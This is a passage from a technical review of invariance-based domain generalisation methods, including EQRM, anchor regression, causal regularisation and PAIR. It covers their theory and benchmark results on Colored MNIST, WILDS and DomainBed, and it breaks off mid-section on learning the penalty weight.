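Suppose one predictor's risks follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05, while a more stable predictor's have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.01. Their $\alpha$-quantiles are $0.20+0.05z$ and $0.25+0.01z$, where $z$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard Gaussian. The two are equal at $z=1.25$, where $\alpha$ is about 0.89. Below that level, the criterion selects the predictor with the lower mean. At $\alpha=0.95$, it selects the more stable one, whose quantile is 0.266 compared with 0.282.

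Anchor regression has a similar interpretation when all the variables are Gaussian. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that its objective then equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. Minimising the 95th percentile requires $\gamma=3.84$, and ordinary least squares minimises roughly the 68th. They advise against using this relationship on real data, which are rarely Gaussian.

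### Estimating the risk distribution from a few environments

The training data supply only one risk per environment. The practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), uses kernel smoothing to turn these risks into a continuous distribution, centring a Gaussian curve on each risk and averaging the curves. The distribution extends beyond the largest training risk, so the method allows for new environments with higher risks than any in training. The width of the curves, set by a standard statistical rule, determines how much higher.

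Eastwood and colleagues prove a generalisation bound that holds for all candidate predictors at once. With high probability, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile is within $\epsilon_1$ of the true quantile at the slightly lower level $\alpha-\epsilon_2$. The error $\epsilon_1$ shrinks as each environment supplies more examples, but $\epsilon_2$ shrinks only as the number of environments grows, so more data from the same four hospitals cannot make $\alpha$ an accurate probability.

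The risks observed at four hospitals give almost no information about quantiles above about 80%, because for a predictor fixed in advance, a fifth hospital from the same distribution has a one-in-five chance of having the highest risk of the five. Any estimate of those higher quantiles depends mainly on the smoothing rule. Eastwood and colleagues accept that with few environments $\alpha$ still controls caution but has a less precise meaning.

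### Recovering the causal predictor as alpha approaches 1

If the estimated risk distribution is Gaussian, its $\alpha$-quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and this multiple grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In that limit, the criterion forces the risks to be equal, much as V-REx does with a large penalty on their variance. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every domain. The result also holds when the distribution is estimated by kernel smoothing, given a suitable rule for choosing the kernel width.

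This limit is the causal predictor under some further conditions. The label must be a linear function of the inputs plus noise, the loss must be squared error, and the causal predictor must have the same risk in every environment. The environments must also differ enough that every other linear predictor with equal risk across them has a higher risk than the causal one. The proof does not require a particular kind of intervention, unlike the corresponding theorem for V-REx. But because the causal predictor's risk must be equal across environments, the method shares V-REx's weakness when some environments have noisier labels.

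In a simulation with 1,000 environments, one input was a cause of the label and the other was an effect of the label that was more predictive but less stable. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the coefficient on the cause approached its true value and the coefficient on the effect approached zero. Each setting of $\alpha$ also gave the lowest risk at its corresponding quantile, as expected with enough environments.

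### Results for quantile risk minimisation

On Colored MNIST, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 71.6% for V-REx, 69.7% for IRM and 27.9% for ERM. A network trained on greyscale digits reached 72.1%. These figures are for networks first trained with ERM. From a random start, EQRM reached only 53.4%, and V-REx and IRM did similarly badly. The task is a weak test of $\alpha$ as a probability, because there are only two training environments and the test environment reverses the colours, so it is not drawn from the same distribution. In this task $\alpha$ acts as another penalty weight.

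Two datasets from WILDS have enough environments to test the idea properly. In iWildCam, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. In OGB-MolPCBA, models classify molecules, with more than 40,000 environments for training and more than 40,000 for testing. The table gives the loss across test environments.

| Method | iWildCam, mean | iWildCam, 90th percentile | iWildCam, worst | MolPCBA, mean | MolPCBA, 99th percentile | MolPCBA, worst |
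|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 0.051 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 0.052 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 0.052 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 0.053 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

On MolPCBA, higher settings of $\alpha$ lowered the worst loss and slightly raised the mean loss, as the theory predicts. An environment contains only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst loss may depend on one or two molecules, which makes its reduction less impressive. The 99th-percentile loss improved only slightly.

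On iWildCam, the more cautious, high settings of $\alpha$ also improved the mean loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that this may be because the test cameras are few and unrepresentative, or harder than the training ones. Nor did each $\alpha$ reliably minimise the loss at its corresponding quantile. The lowest median loss came from $\alpha=0.9$ rather than $\alpha=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.25$ gave a mean loss of 2.03, much worse than ERM.

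Eastwood and colleagues also tested EQRM on five image datasets from DomainBed, a standard benchmark suite for domain generalisation. Its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 61.9% for V-REx. CORAL did better at 64.6%. Each of these datasets has only four or six environments, too few to compare quantiles meaningfully.

### Penalising each variable by its instability

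Anchor regression and quantile risk minimisation judge the predictor as a whole. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, instead charge for each input variable according to how unstable it looks. They prove that finding an exactly invariant linear predictor is computationally hard in general, so they propose a penalty with weights that a computer can calculate beforehand:

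$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{2|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of training environments, and $w_k(j)$ measures how much predictions vary between them when variable $j$ is included. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much this instability counts against a variable. When $\gamma = 0$, the method is pooled least squares. $k$ controls how much computation goes into the weights.

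In the simplest version, $k=1$, the weight comes from regressing $Y$ on variable $j$ alone. Let $\beta_j^e$ be the resulting coefficient in environment $e$ and $\bar\beta_j$ the coefficient in the pooled data. Then

$$w_1(j)=\sqrt{\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}_e[X_j^2]\,(\beta_j^e-\bar\beta_j)^2}.$$

A variable with the same coefficient in every environment has weight zero, so it incurs no penalty. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it can remove an unstable variable at a finite $\gamma$ by setting its coefficient to zero, whereas a penalty on the square would only shrink the coefficient.

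Gu and colleagues prove that this happens with $k=1$ if the truly invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. This is a demanding condition. If two causes of the label are correlated, more strongly in one environment than in another, the coefficient of each variable on its own differs between environments even though its true effect does not, and the method penalises both. Larger values of $k$ rely on weaker assumptions but require more computation. When $k$ equals the number of variables, the conditions are no stricter than those for an earlier method that needs exponential time.

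The penalised solution also minimises the worst-case squared error, relative to predicting zero, over a set of distributions in which the inputs have the same second moments as in the pooled data. The average product of $X_j$ and $Y$ can differ from its pooled value by up to $\gamma w_1(j)$. The method thus allows for no change in the relations that were stable in training and for larger changes in those that were not. The worst case in anchor regression instead involves shifts in the variables themselves.

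### Causal regularisation

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use two environments and need neither an anchor nor a linear model of how the data arose. Write $G_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]$ and $Z_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XY]$. They look for coefficients $\beta^\star$ at which the risks in the two environments have the same gradient, which means solving

$$(G_1-G_2)\,\beta^\star=Z_1-Z_2.$$

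At $\beta^\star$, a tiny change in the coefficients changes both risks equally. The risks themselves can differ, which V-REx would penalise. The penalty grows with the distance from $\beta^\star$:

$$\min_\beta\ \tfrac12\big(R^1(\beta)+R^2(\beta)\big)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta-\beta^\star)^\top G^{+}(\beta-\beta^\star),$$

where $G^{+}$ is $G_1-G_2$ with any negative eigenvalues made positive. Without that change, the penalty could reward moving away from $\beta^\star$ in some directions. At $\gamma=0$ the solution is pooled least squares, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches $\beta^\star$.

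As in anchor regression, the objective equals a worst-case risk. Here the class of environments contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix is bounded above by the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times a matrix built from the difference between the two environments. The proof requires only finite second moments.

Berarducci and colleagues give an example in which anchor regression misses the causal coefficients. The input $X_1$ causes $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$, so the causal coefficients are 1 and 0. One environment shifts $X_1$ by a random amount with mean 3, and the other shifts $X_2$ by a random amount with mean 1. If the anchor is the environment's label, an infinite $\gamma$ requires only that the average error be the same in both environments. This gives one equation for two unknown coefficients, so a whole line of solutions satisfies it, including the causal one.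 Anchor regression picks the solution with the lowest training error, which relies on $X_2$. The equation for $\beta^\star$ uses second moments to give two conditions, which only the causal coefficients meet. The example puts anchor regression at a disadvantage, since a third environment with a suitably different shift would give it another equation.

Berarducci and colleagues distinguish robustness from causality. The limit $\beta^\star$ is causal if the mean label given its causes is linear and the same across environments, the average product of each input with the causal predictor's error is the same across environments, and $G_1-G_2$ is invertible. In another of their examples, one environment shifts $Y$ directly, and the coefficients tend to 0.44 and $-0.92$, although the causal ones are again 1 and 0.

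One study compared causal regularisation with least squares on measurements of ten genes in single cells, using nine genes to predict the tenth. One training environment had 11,485 untreated cells, and the other had 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes. The test covered 417 other interventions. With all the training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of test environments, mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells per training environment, causal regularisation had the lower error in about 77%, and its largest gains came where least squares did worst. The comparison does not include other forms of regularisation, so some of the benefit in small samples may not be due to invariance.

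More than half of the 417 test environments lay outside the class covered by the guarantee at the chosen $\gamma$.

### Four answers to one regression problem

These methods behave differently at high settings on the regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues. In that problem, $X_1$ is a cause of the target, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 or 20. Pooled least squares gives coefficients of about 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$. The results below follow from each method's definition, assuming unlimited data.

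| Method | Coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the parameter rises |
|---|---|
| Anchor regression, environment as anchor | Stay at 0.06 and 0.94 |
| Quantile risk minimisation | Approach 0 and 1 |
| Causal regularisation | Approach 0 and 1 |
| Gu and colleagues, $k=1$ | Reach 1 and 0 when $\gamma$ is about 44 |

Anchor regression gives the same predictor at every penalty strength. Every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the average error is always zero and there is nothing to penalise. Quantile risk minimisation ends at $X_2$, the only linear predictor with equal risks. Causal regularisation also ends at $X_2$, because the average product of $X_2$ with the noise in $Y$ differs between environments, which violates the condition for a causal limit. The penalty from Gu and colleagues removes $X_2$, because the coefficient of $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, while that of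 $X_2$ alone rises from 0.95 to 0.98. The required $\gamma$, which assumes that $X_2$ is first rescaled to have a pooled variance of 1, is large because the two coefficients of $X_2$ are so close.

A non-causal predictor can also be robust. If future environments differ from the training ones only in having a larger $\sigma^2$, predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is safer, because its mean squared error is always 1 while that of the causal predictor is $\sigma^2$. If someone intervenes on $X_2$, the causal predictor is safer. Before choosing a degree of invariance, a developer has to decide which changes the predictor should withstand, and cannot express that decision as a single number.

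### Setting the parameter without the test environment

The parameters differ in what they mean and in the knowledge a developer needs to set them.

| Method | What the parameter sets | What a developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | Largest shift, relative to training | How far future shifts will exceed past ones in the anchor's directions |
| Quantile risk minimisation | Share of environments in which the risk bound should hold | The tolerable failure rate, and that environments are a random sample |
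| Gu and colleagues | Possible change in each variable's relation to the label | How far unstable relations may drift |
| Causal regularisation | Size of the permitted change in second moments | How far new environments will exceed the observed difference |

The main objection is that the right degree of invariance depends on the test environment, which nobody has seen. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with cows and camels. Suppose 95% of the animals appear on their usual background in one training environment and 70% in the other. Using the background should help in a new environment if the figure there is above 50%, but ignoring it is safer if the figure is close to zero. The two training environments do not determine which case will arise.

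This objection applies equally to methods without an adjustable parameter. In anchor regression, least squares and full invariance correspond to $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=\infty$, so choosing either assumes something about future shifts. An explicit parameter makes that assumption visible, but it does not provide the missing information about those shifts, and the available ways of estimating a good value all have limits.

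Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, with each value of the anchor appearing in either the training data or the held-out data, but not both. The developer chooses a quantile of the error, such as the 90th percentile, and picks the $\gamma$ that minimises it on the held-out values. This works if future differences resemble past ones and there are enough anchor values to estimate a quantile. The bicycle data had hundreds of anchor values, one for each day, but a dataset with four hospitals would have too few.

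Berarducci and colleagues also use cross-validation, but they choose the $\gamma$ with the smallest held-out penalty, ignoring prediction error. With unlimited data the penalty can only fall as $\gamma$ rises, so this rule favours the largest candidate value. In two of their simulations it selected 30, the largest value they tried. When it selects a smaller value, it does so because $\beta^\star$ is hard to estimate from limited data. The rule therefore does not balance robustness against accuracy on the training distribution, although $\gamma$ is meant to set that balance.

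Of the four parameters, $\alpha$ is the easiest to discuss with people outside the field, since a hospital regulator could reasonably specify 95%. But its meaning depends on how the environments were collected. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that independent sampling is rare in practice because, for example, hospitals share funders and suppliers. To address this, they propose choosing 100 American hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training at the desired $\alpha$, and then installing the system in all American hospitals. They concede that this would be slow and expensive, and that new hospitals could still fall outside the distribution.

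## The case for treating invariance and fit as separate objectives

Chen and colleagues blame many of the failures of IRMv1 and similar methods on adding penalties to the training loss, rather than on the goal of invariance. Their alternative, Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), keeps the training loss and the penalties as separate objectives. The developer chooses the ratio between the objectives in advance, and an algorithm readjusts their weights at every training step.

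PAIR addresses two problems with training on a weighted sum of invariance and fit objectives. First, the objectives may rank the desired predictor below a worse one, in which case no choice of weights can select it. Second, even with suitable objectives, a sum with fixed weights can miss useful compromises between them.

### A predictor that no penalty weight can select

The two-bit counterexample from Kamath and colleagues, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), shows how the objectives can be wrong. The table gives each predictor's average training loss and two measures of its distance from invariance, calculated from the predictor itself: the IRMv1 gradient penalty, summed over the two environments, and the variance of the two losses, which V-REx penalises.

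| Predictor | Average loss | Gradient penalty | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.156 | 0.0000035 | 0.000030 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.159 | 0 | 0.000068 |
| Invariant | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

If the only objectives are the loss and the gradient penalty, the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal. The scalar IRM solution has the same penalty and a lower loss, so its total is lower at every penalty weight, and optimising these two objectives more carefully will not recover the invariant predictor.

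With the variance as a third objective, the scalar IRM solution no longer dominates. Chen and colleagues call this set of objectives IRMX:

$$\min_{\varphi}\Big(\tfrac1m\sum_e R^e(\varphi),\ \ \sum_e\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2,\ \ \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\varphi)\big)\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of training environments. Minimising a list of objectives means looking for its Pareto optimal solutions.

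Their Proposition 1 covers every two-bit problem in which the digit's error rate is fixed and the colour's varies. They state that a predictor has zero gradient penalty and equal losses exactly when it satisfies the ideal IRM criterion, under either square or logistic loss. This requires only two environments with different colour error rates. For square loss, a zero gradient means that the average squared prediction equals the average product of prediction and label. If the losses are also equal, both averages must be the same in every environment, which leaves only the invariant predictor and the constant zero.

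The proof assumes that flipping both bits reverses the sign of the prediction. Without that assumption, many other predictors pass both tests. But under square loss the invariant predictor has the lowest loss of them all, so it remains Pareto optimal.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone resolves the counterexample, but give an empirical reason for keeping both penalties. When they trained on versions of Colored MNIST with increasingly similar colour error rates, V-REx lost accuracy more sharply than IRMv1. When two environments are nearly alike, their losses are too, so the variance provides only a weak training signal, which noise in small batches can hide.

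### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose that training can reach three solutions, whose loss and penalty are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are Pareto optimal. With penalty weight $\lambda$, their totals are $\lambda$, $0.6(1+\lambda)$ and 1. The middle solution beats the first only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and beats the last only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.67, so it never has the lowest total. As $\lambda$ rises past 1, the best solution switches from the one with zero loss to the one with zero penalty.

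The middle solution lies above the straight line between its neighbours, on a non-convex part of the Pareto front. If it were below that line, at (0.4, 0.4), any weight between about 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. A method that searches for a Pareto optimal solution with equal loss and penalty would find the middle solution in either position.

This argument applies only to compromises between invariance and fit. A weighted sum easily reaches full invariance at (1, 0), where the penalty is zero. More generally, as the weight on the penalty grows, the lowest achievable sum approaches that of the best-fitting predictor with zero penalty. If that predictor is the goal, a non-convex front is no obstacle in principle.

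Chen and colleagues reply that exact invariance is often unattainable because the relation between the stable features and the label is noisy. A developer then has to accept small non-zero penalties, and the desired solution may lie on a non-convex part of the front. Chen and colleagues do not establish that real networks have fronts of this shape. Their evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which PAIR outperformed a search over fixed weights.

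### When the gradients conflict

Gradient descent can also work poorly when the objectives have conflicting gradients. In the counterexample, a predictor of the form $0.8X_1+vX_2$, where $v$ is the reliance on colour, has an average loss of $0.18-0.198v+0.5v^2$, and the variance of its losses is $0.000324v^2$. At $v=0.1$, increasing $v$ lowers the average loss but raises the variance, and the gradient of the average loss is about 1,500 times larger than that of the variance.

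A weight of 1,000 on the variance leaves $v$ at 0.12, 10,000 leaves it at 0.026, and 100,000 leaves it at 0.003. These weights depend on the scale of the losses and on how different the two environments are, so a developer could hardly guess them in advance. A good weight does exist here, because the front is convex along this line, but it is hard to find.

Chen and colleagues looked for conflict in neural networks by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient of the ERM loss and the gradients of seven penalties. The similarity is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. Averaged over the 50 epochs after an initial period of ordinary training, it was low for all seven penalties, including IRMv1, V-REx and the calibration penalty CLOvE. Low similarity is weaker evidence of conflict than negative similarity would be, because perpendicular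 gradients do not interfere with each other to first order. But IRMv1's accuracy depended heavily on the penalty weight and on the length of the initial training, especially in the version of Colored MNIST based on the counterexample.

### How PAIR sets the weights

PAIR trains in two phases. In the descent phase, it minimises only the ERM loss for a fixed number of steps to bring the network close to the Pareto front. In the balance phase, it uses all the objectives to move the network towards a chosen point on the front.

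The developer specifies that point with a preference $p_i$ for each objective $L_i$. The target is a Pareto optimal solution at which all the products $p_iL_i$ are equal, so an objective with a larger preference has a smaller value. For example, if the preference is 1 for the loss and 10 for a penalty, the penalty at the target is one-tenth as large as the loss.

For the balance phase, Chen and colleagues adapt EPO, an existing algorithm by Mahapatra and Rajan. With $k$ objectives, each step begins by computing the share of each objective in the weighted total and how uneven those shares are:

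$$\hat L_i=\frac{p_iL_i}{\sum_jp_jL_j},\qquad \mu=\sum_i\hat L_i\log(k\hat L_i).$$

The measure $\mu$ is zero when all the shares are equal. The algorithm then solves a small linear program to find non-negative weights that add up to 1 for the objectives' gradients. The weighted gradient should even out the shares as quickly as possible without increasing the objective that has the largest share. The algorithm updates the network by one step along this gradient, then repeats the calculation.

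At the ERM solution of the counterexample, the variance makes up 99.9% of the weighted total when the preferences for the loss, the gradient penalty and the variance are 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$, so PAIR would begin by reducing the variance. In Chen and colleagues' Colored MNIST runs, the penalties gained weight early in the balance phase while the ERM loss kept a substantial share. The penalties dominated later, as the network approached the front.

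The convergence guarantee that PAIR inherits from EPO assumes exact losses and gradients, but practical training estimates them from batches. A gradient method can also stop wherever the gradients give no direction that improves every objective. *Moment Alignment* (2025), a paper on matching gradients across environments, proves that for convex losses these points are weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other solution is better on every objective. Its one-dimensional counterexample shows that this can fail without convexity. For example, if two losses peak at the same point, both gradients are zero there, although a step in either direction lowers both losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so a balanced stopping point may not be on the Pareto front.

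Computing separate gradients for every objective over the whole of a large network takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues usually compute the weights from the gradients of the final classifier alone. On two large datasets they also froze the featuriser after the descent phase, so the balance phase could only change how the classifier used features that ERM had already learned. The two-batch estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can be negative, but EPO accepts only non-negative values, so Chen and colleagues multiply negative estimates by a negative constant, which they tune for each dataset. They acknowledge that this does not recover the true penalty.

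### How much fit the preferences give up

The ideal preference for an objective is the inverse of its value at the desired solution. Nobody knows these values in advance, and if the desired solution is exactly invariant, the ideal penalty preferences are infinite. Chen and colleagues recommend very large penalty preferences, with 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$ as the default set of preferences.

In the counterexample, where the loss is about 0.18, the default sets a target variance of about $1.8\times10^{-13}$. Along the line of predictors $0.8X_1+vX_2$, this corresponds to a colour coefficient of about 0.00002, compared with 0.25 for ERM. A fixed weight of about 13 million on the variance would give the same result. The average loss rises from 0.156 to 0.180, which is the full increase required for invariance in this problem. These preferences put invariance first and use the training loss mainly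 to choose among predictors that are already almost invariant, even though they are described in terms of trade-offs.

No realistic sample can verify that such a target has been met. Suppose two environments have the same true loss, the loss on individual examples has a standard deviation of 0.3, and each environment supplies 10,000 examples. Chance alone would then give the two average losses a variance of about 0.000005, more than 20 million times the target. A network can equalise its losses on the training sample much more precisely than this, but the equality will not carry over to new data.

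The same problem weakens the finite-sample guarantee. Theorem 4.1 relaxes the target so that the products $p_iL_i$ may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. Given enough data, the solution found on the sample meets this relaxed target on the full distribution with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and its training loss is close to the lowest among candidates that do. For a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate predictors and losses no larger than $L_{\max}$, the required number of examples is

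$$n\ \ge\ \frac{32\,L_{\max}^2\,p_{\max}^2}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{2k|\mathcal F|}{\gamma},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest preference and $\delta$ is the smallest margin by which any candidate meets or misses the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

If any candidate meets the relaxed target, $\delta$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. With the default preferences, losses bounded by 1 and a million examples, $\varepsilon$ would then have to be at least 5.7 billion. That would allow a variance of 0.0057, about 80 times that of the scalar IRM solution, so the theorem could not rule that solution out. The theorem also assumes that every objective is an average over individual examples, which is not strictly true of a variance of risks or a squared average gradient.

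PAIR's accuracy on Colored MNIST changed little over a wide range of preferences, as expected, since all sufficiently large preferences specify nearly the same solution. This makes PAIR easier to use. But a preference of $10^{10}$, like IRMv1's penalty weight, does not correspond to any particular set of future environments, whereas the parameters of anchor regression and quantile risk minimisation do.

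### Results on Colored MNIST

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR on the original Colored MNIST and on a version with the counterexample's error rates. IRMX uses the same objectives as PAIR but puts one fixed weight on the sum of the two penalties, while PAIR computes its weights from the classifier's gradients. The table shows test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Original | Counterexample version |
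|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX, fixed weight | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Trained without colour | 72.2% | 86.5% |

PAIR improved on IRMv1 by 1.9 and 6.9 points on the two tasks, but it beat V-REx alone by only 0.6 and 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison on different hardware, its lead over V-REx was 0.3 points on each task. Most of the gain over IRMv1 on the counterexample version therefore comes from requiring equal losses rather than from the method of setting the weights. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for all these methods using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer would not have.

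The second task does not directly test Proposition 1 either. The predictors in the exact two-bit problem differ only in confidence, so the differences in accuracy between trained networks must come from something else, such as how well they learn to recognise the digit.

The comparison with fixed weights is more favourable to PAIR. Chen and colleagues gave the two penalties separate weights and tried every power of ten from 1 to 1,000,000 for each, with six lengths of initial training. They later extended the range to $10^{12}$. For each length of initial training, PAIR did at least as well as the best fixed weights they tried. The grid is coarse, so other fixed weights might match PAIR, but PAIR clearly needed much less tuning.

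Another experiment started from a network trained on greyscale digits, so it had not learned to rely on colour. In one version of the task, further training with IRMv1 or fixed-weight IRMX destroyed the network's invariance, while V-REx and PAIR preserved it. This again suggests that equal losses matter more than adaptive weights.

The weights made more difference when there were more penalties. With the IRMv1, V-REx, information-bottleneck and gradient-variance penalties combined, average accuracy on the two tasks was 59.8% for a weighted sum and 75.2% for PAIR, which was still slightly below the 76.1% for V-REx alone in the same experiments. When Chen and colleagues combined IRMv1 with the CLOvE penalty, PAIR did worse than the weighted sum, at 70.4% compared with 72.0%. They accept that PAIR is not guaranteed to do better when the objectives are badly chosen.

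They also tested a regression problem in which $Y=\sin(X_1)+1$ and $X_2$ has no effect. The two training environments cover different regions of the plane, so a network can use $X_2$ to identify a point's environment. When the regions were Gaussian clouds, IRMv1 and V-REx failed to remove the dependence on $X_2$, whereas PAIR removed it almost completely. However, this problem involves no conflict between invariance and fit. $X_1$ determines $Y$ exactly, so the right predictor has zero loss, zero IRMv1 penalty and zero variance in loss across environments. The same is true of any other predictor that fits the training data perfectly, so PAIR's success must depend on the path its training takes.

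### Results on WILDS

The more realistic test used six WILDS datasets. Four appeared above: tumour detection (Camelyon17), toxic comments (CivilComments), land use (FMoW) and animal photographs (iWildCam). The other two are PovertyMap and RxRx1. In PovertyMap, models estimate wealth from satellite images of unseen African countries. In RxRx1, they use microscope images from new experimental batches to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received. LISA is a data augmentation method that blends training examples.

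| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX, fixed weights | LISA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% | 71.5% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.0% | 27.2% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 35.5% |
| iWildCam, F1 score | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
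| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 28.7% | 31.9% | 28.8% |

PAIR had the best average rank of the nine methods compared, at 2.17, followed by LISA at 2.67 and fixed-weight IRMX at 4.00. ERM averaged 4.50. LISA's average rank is 3.00 when calculated from the printed scores, but this does not change the order. PAIR never ranked below third, whereas LISA came first on three datasets and seventh on iWildCam.

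Some of the differences behind the average rank are small. On Camelyon17, PAIR's lead over ERM was 3.7 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 7 points. ERM did better than PAIR on iWildCam and RxRx1, the two datasets on which the featuriser was frozen, so PAIR may have had less opportunity to improve there. On RxRx1, IRMv1 and V-REx lost most of their accuracy while PAIR did not. Adaptive weighting cannot explain this difference, because fixed-weight IRMX did almost as well as PAIR.

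Chen and colleagues also tried nine combinations of fixed weights on CivilComments and FMoW. The best combinations reached 74.3% on CivilComments and 34.4% on FMoW, each about one point below PAIR. The worst reached 70.1% and 13.1%. In practice, adaptive weights may therefore help mainly by avoiding a poor choice of fixed weights rather than by improving on the best one.

PAIR still required some tuning. The preference for the gradient penalty ranged from $10^8$ to $10^{12}$, and only iWildCam used the default values. The results do not include accuracy on the training distribution, so we cannot tell how much fit PAIR gave up for its performance under shift.

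### Choosing between trained models

The same idea can guide the choice between trained models. Models that fit the training environments score well on validation data from those environments, even if they rely on spurious features. Chen and colleagues therefore propose PAIR-s, a selection rule that also uses the penalties.

PAIR-s gives each saved model a score equal to the weighted sum of its losses and penalties, with the normalised preferences as weights. It discards models from early in training and picks one model from each run by this score. It then drops the runs whose validation accuracy is below the midpoint between the lowest and the highest, and chooses among the rest by score. (The published pseudocode selects the highest score. Since a high weighted loss is bad, the sign is presumably reversed somewhere.)

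The clearest effect was on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, which holds out each of three environments in turn. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in these environments. The table gives test accuracy for models selected using only validation data from the training environments. The Fishr method matches the variance of gradients across environments.

| Method and selection rule | 90% held out | 80% held out | 10% held out | Average |
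|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, validation accuracy | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| IRMv1, PAIR-s | 67.4% | 64.8% | 24.2% | 52.2% |
| Fishr, validation accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 51.8% |
| Fishr, PAIR-s | 69.1% | 70.9% | 22.6% | 54.2% |

PAIR-s raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment by 14.3 points, to 24.2%, but lowered it by 4.9 and 7.8 points in the other two. The gain shows that the training runs had produced models that depended less on colour but were not chosen when selecting by accuracy. Accuracy in the reversed environment was still far worse than guessing, so PAIR-s recovered only a small part of the invariance that the task requires.

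The results on photographs were mixed. IRMv1's average accuracy on PACS rose from 83.5% to 85.1%, and its accuracy in the worst environment rose by 7.3 points. On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, its accuracy in the worst environment rose by 1.4 points, but its average fell from 44.9% to 41.1%. Across the three datasets, IRMv1's average fell from 60.0% to 59.5%, while the averages for the three other methods rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Chen and colleagues note that PAIR-s relies on losses estimated from small batches, which can make the scores unreliable.

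### Keeping invariance as a constraint

Some researchers return to the two-level problem that IRMv1 simplified. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gives conditions under which solving that problem also minimises the worst risk over all environments, including unseen ones. It also observes that researchers have hardly examined whether the available optimisation techniques are effective.

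*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) keeps the featuriser and classifier separate. It replaces the requirement that the classifier be optimal in every environment with the condition that its gradient be zero there:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_eR^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla_wR^e(w\circ\varphi)=0\ \text{ for every } e.$$

It solves this problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a constrained problem into smaller ones and updates their solutions in turn. The classifier can have many parameters, so the constraint is stricter than in scalar IRM, where only one number needs a zero gradient. The constraint is still a reliable test only for linear classifiers, a restriction that *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) also notes for IRMv1.

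### Learning the penalty weight

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, train the penalty weight together with the network. They build on earlier work that interprets the IRMv1 penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that is common in image processing. The weight is a function $\lambda(\Psi,\varphi)$ of the featuriser and some extra parameters $\Psi$. Training adjusts $\Psi$ to increase the penalty term and $\varphi$ to reduce the whole objective:

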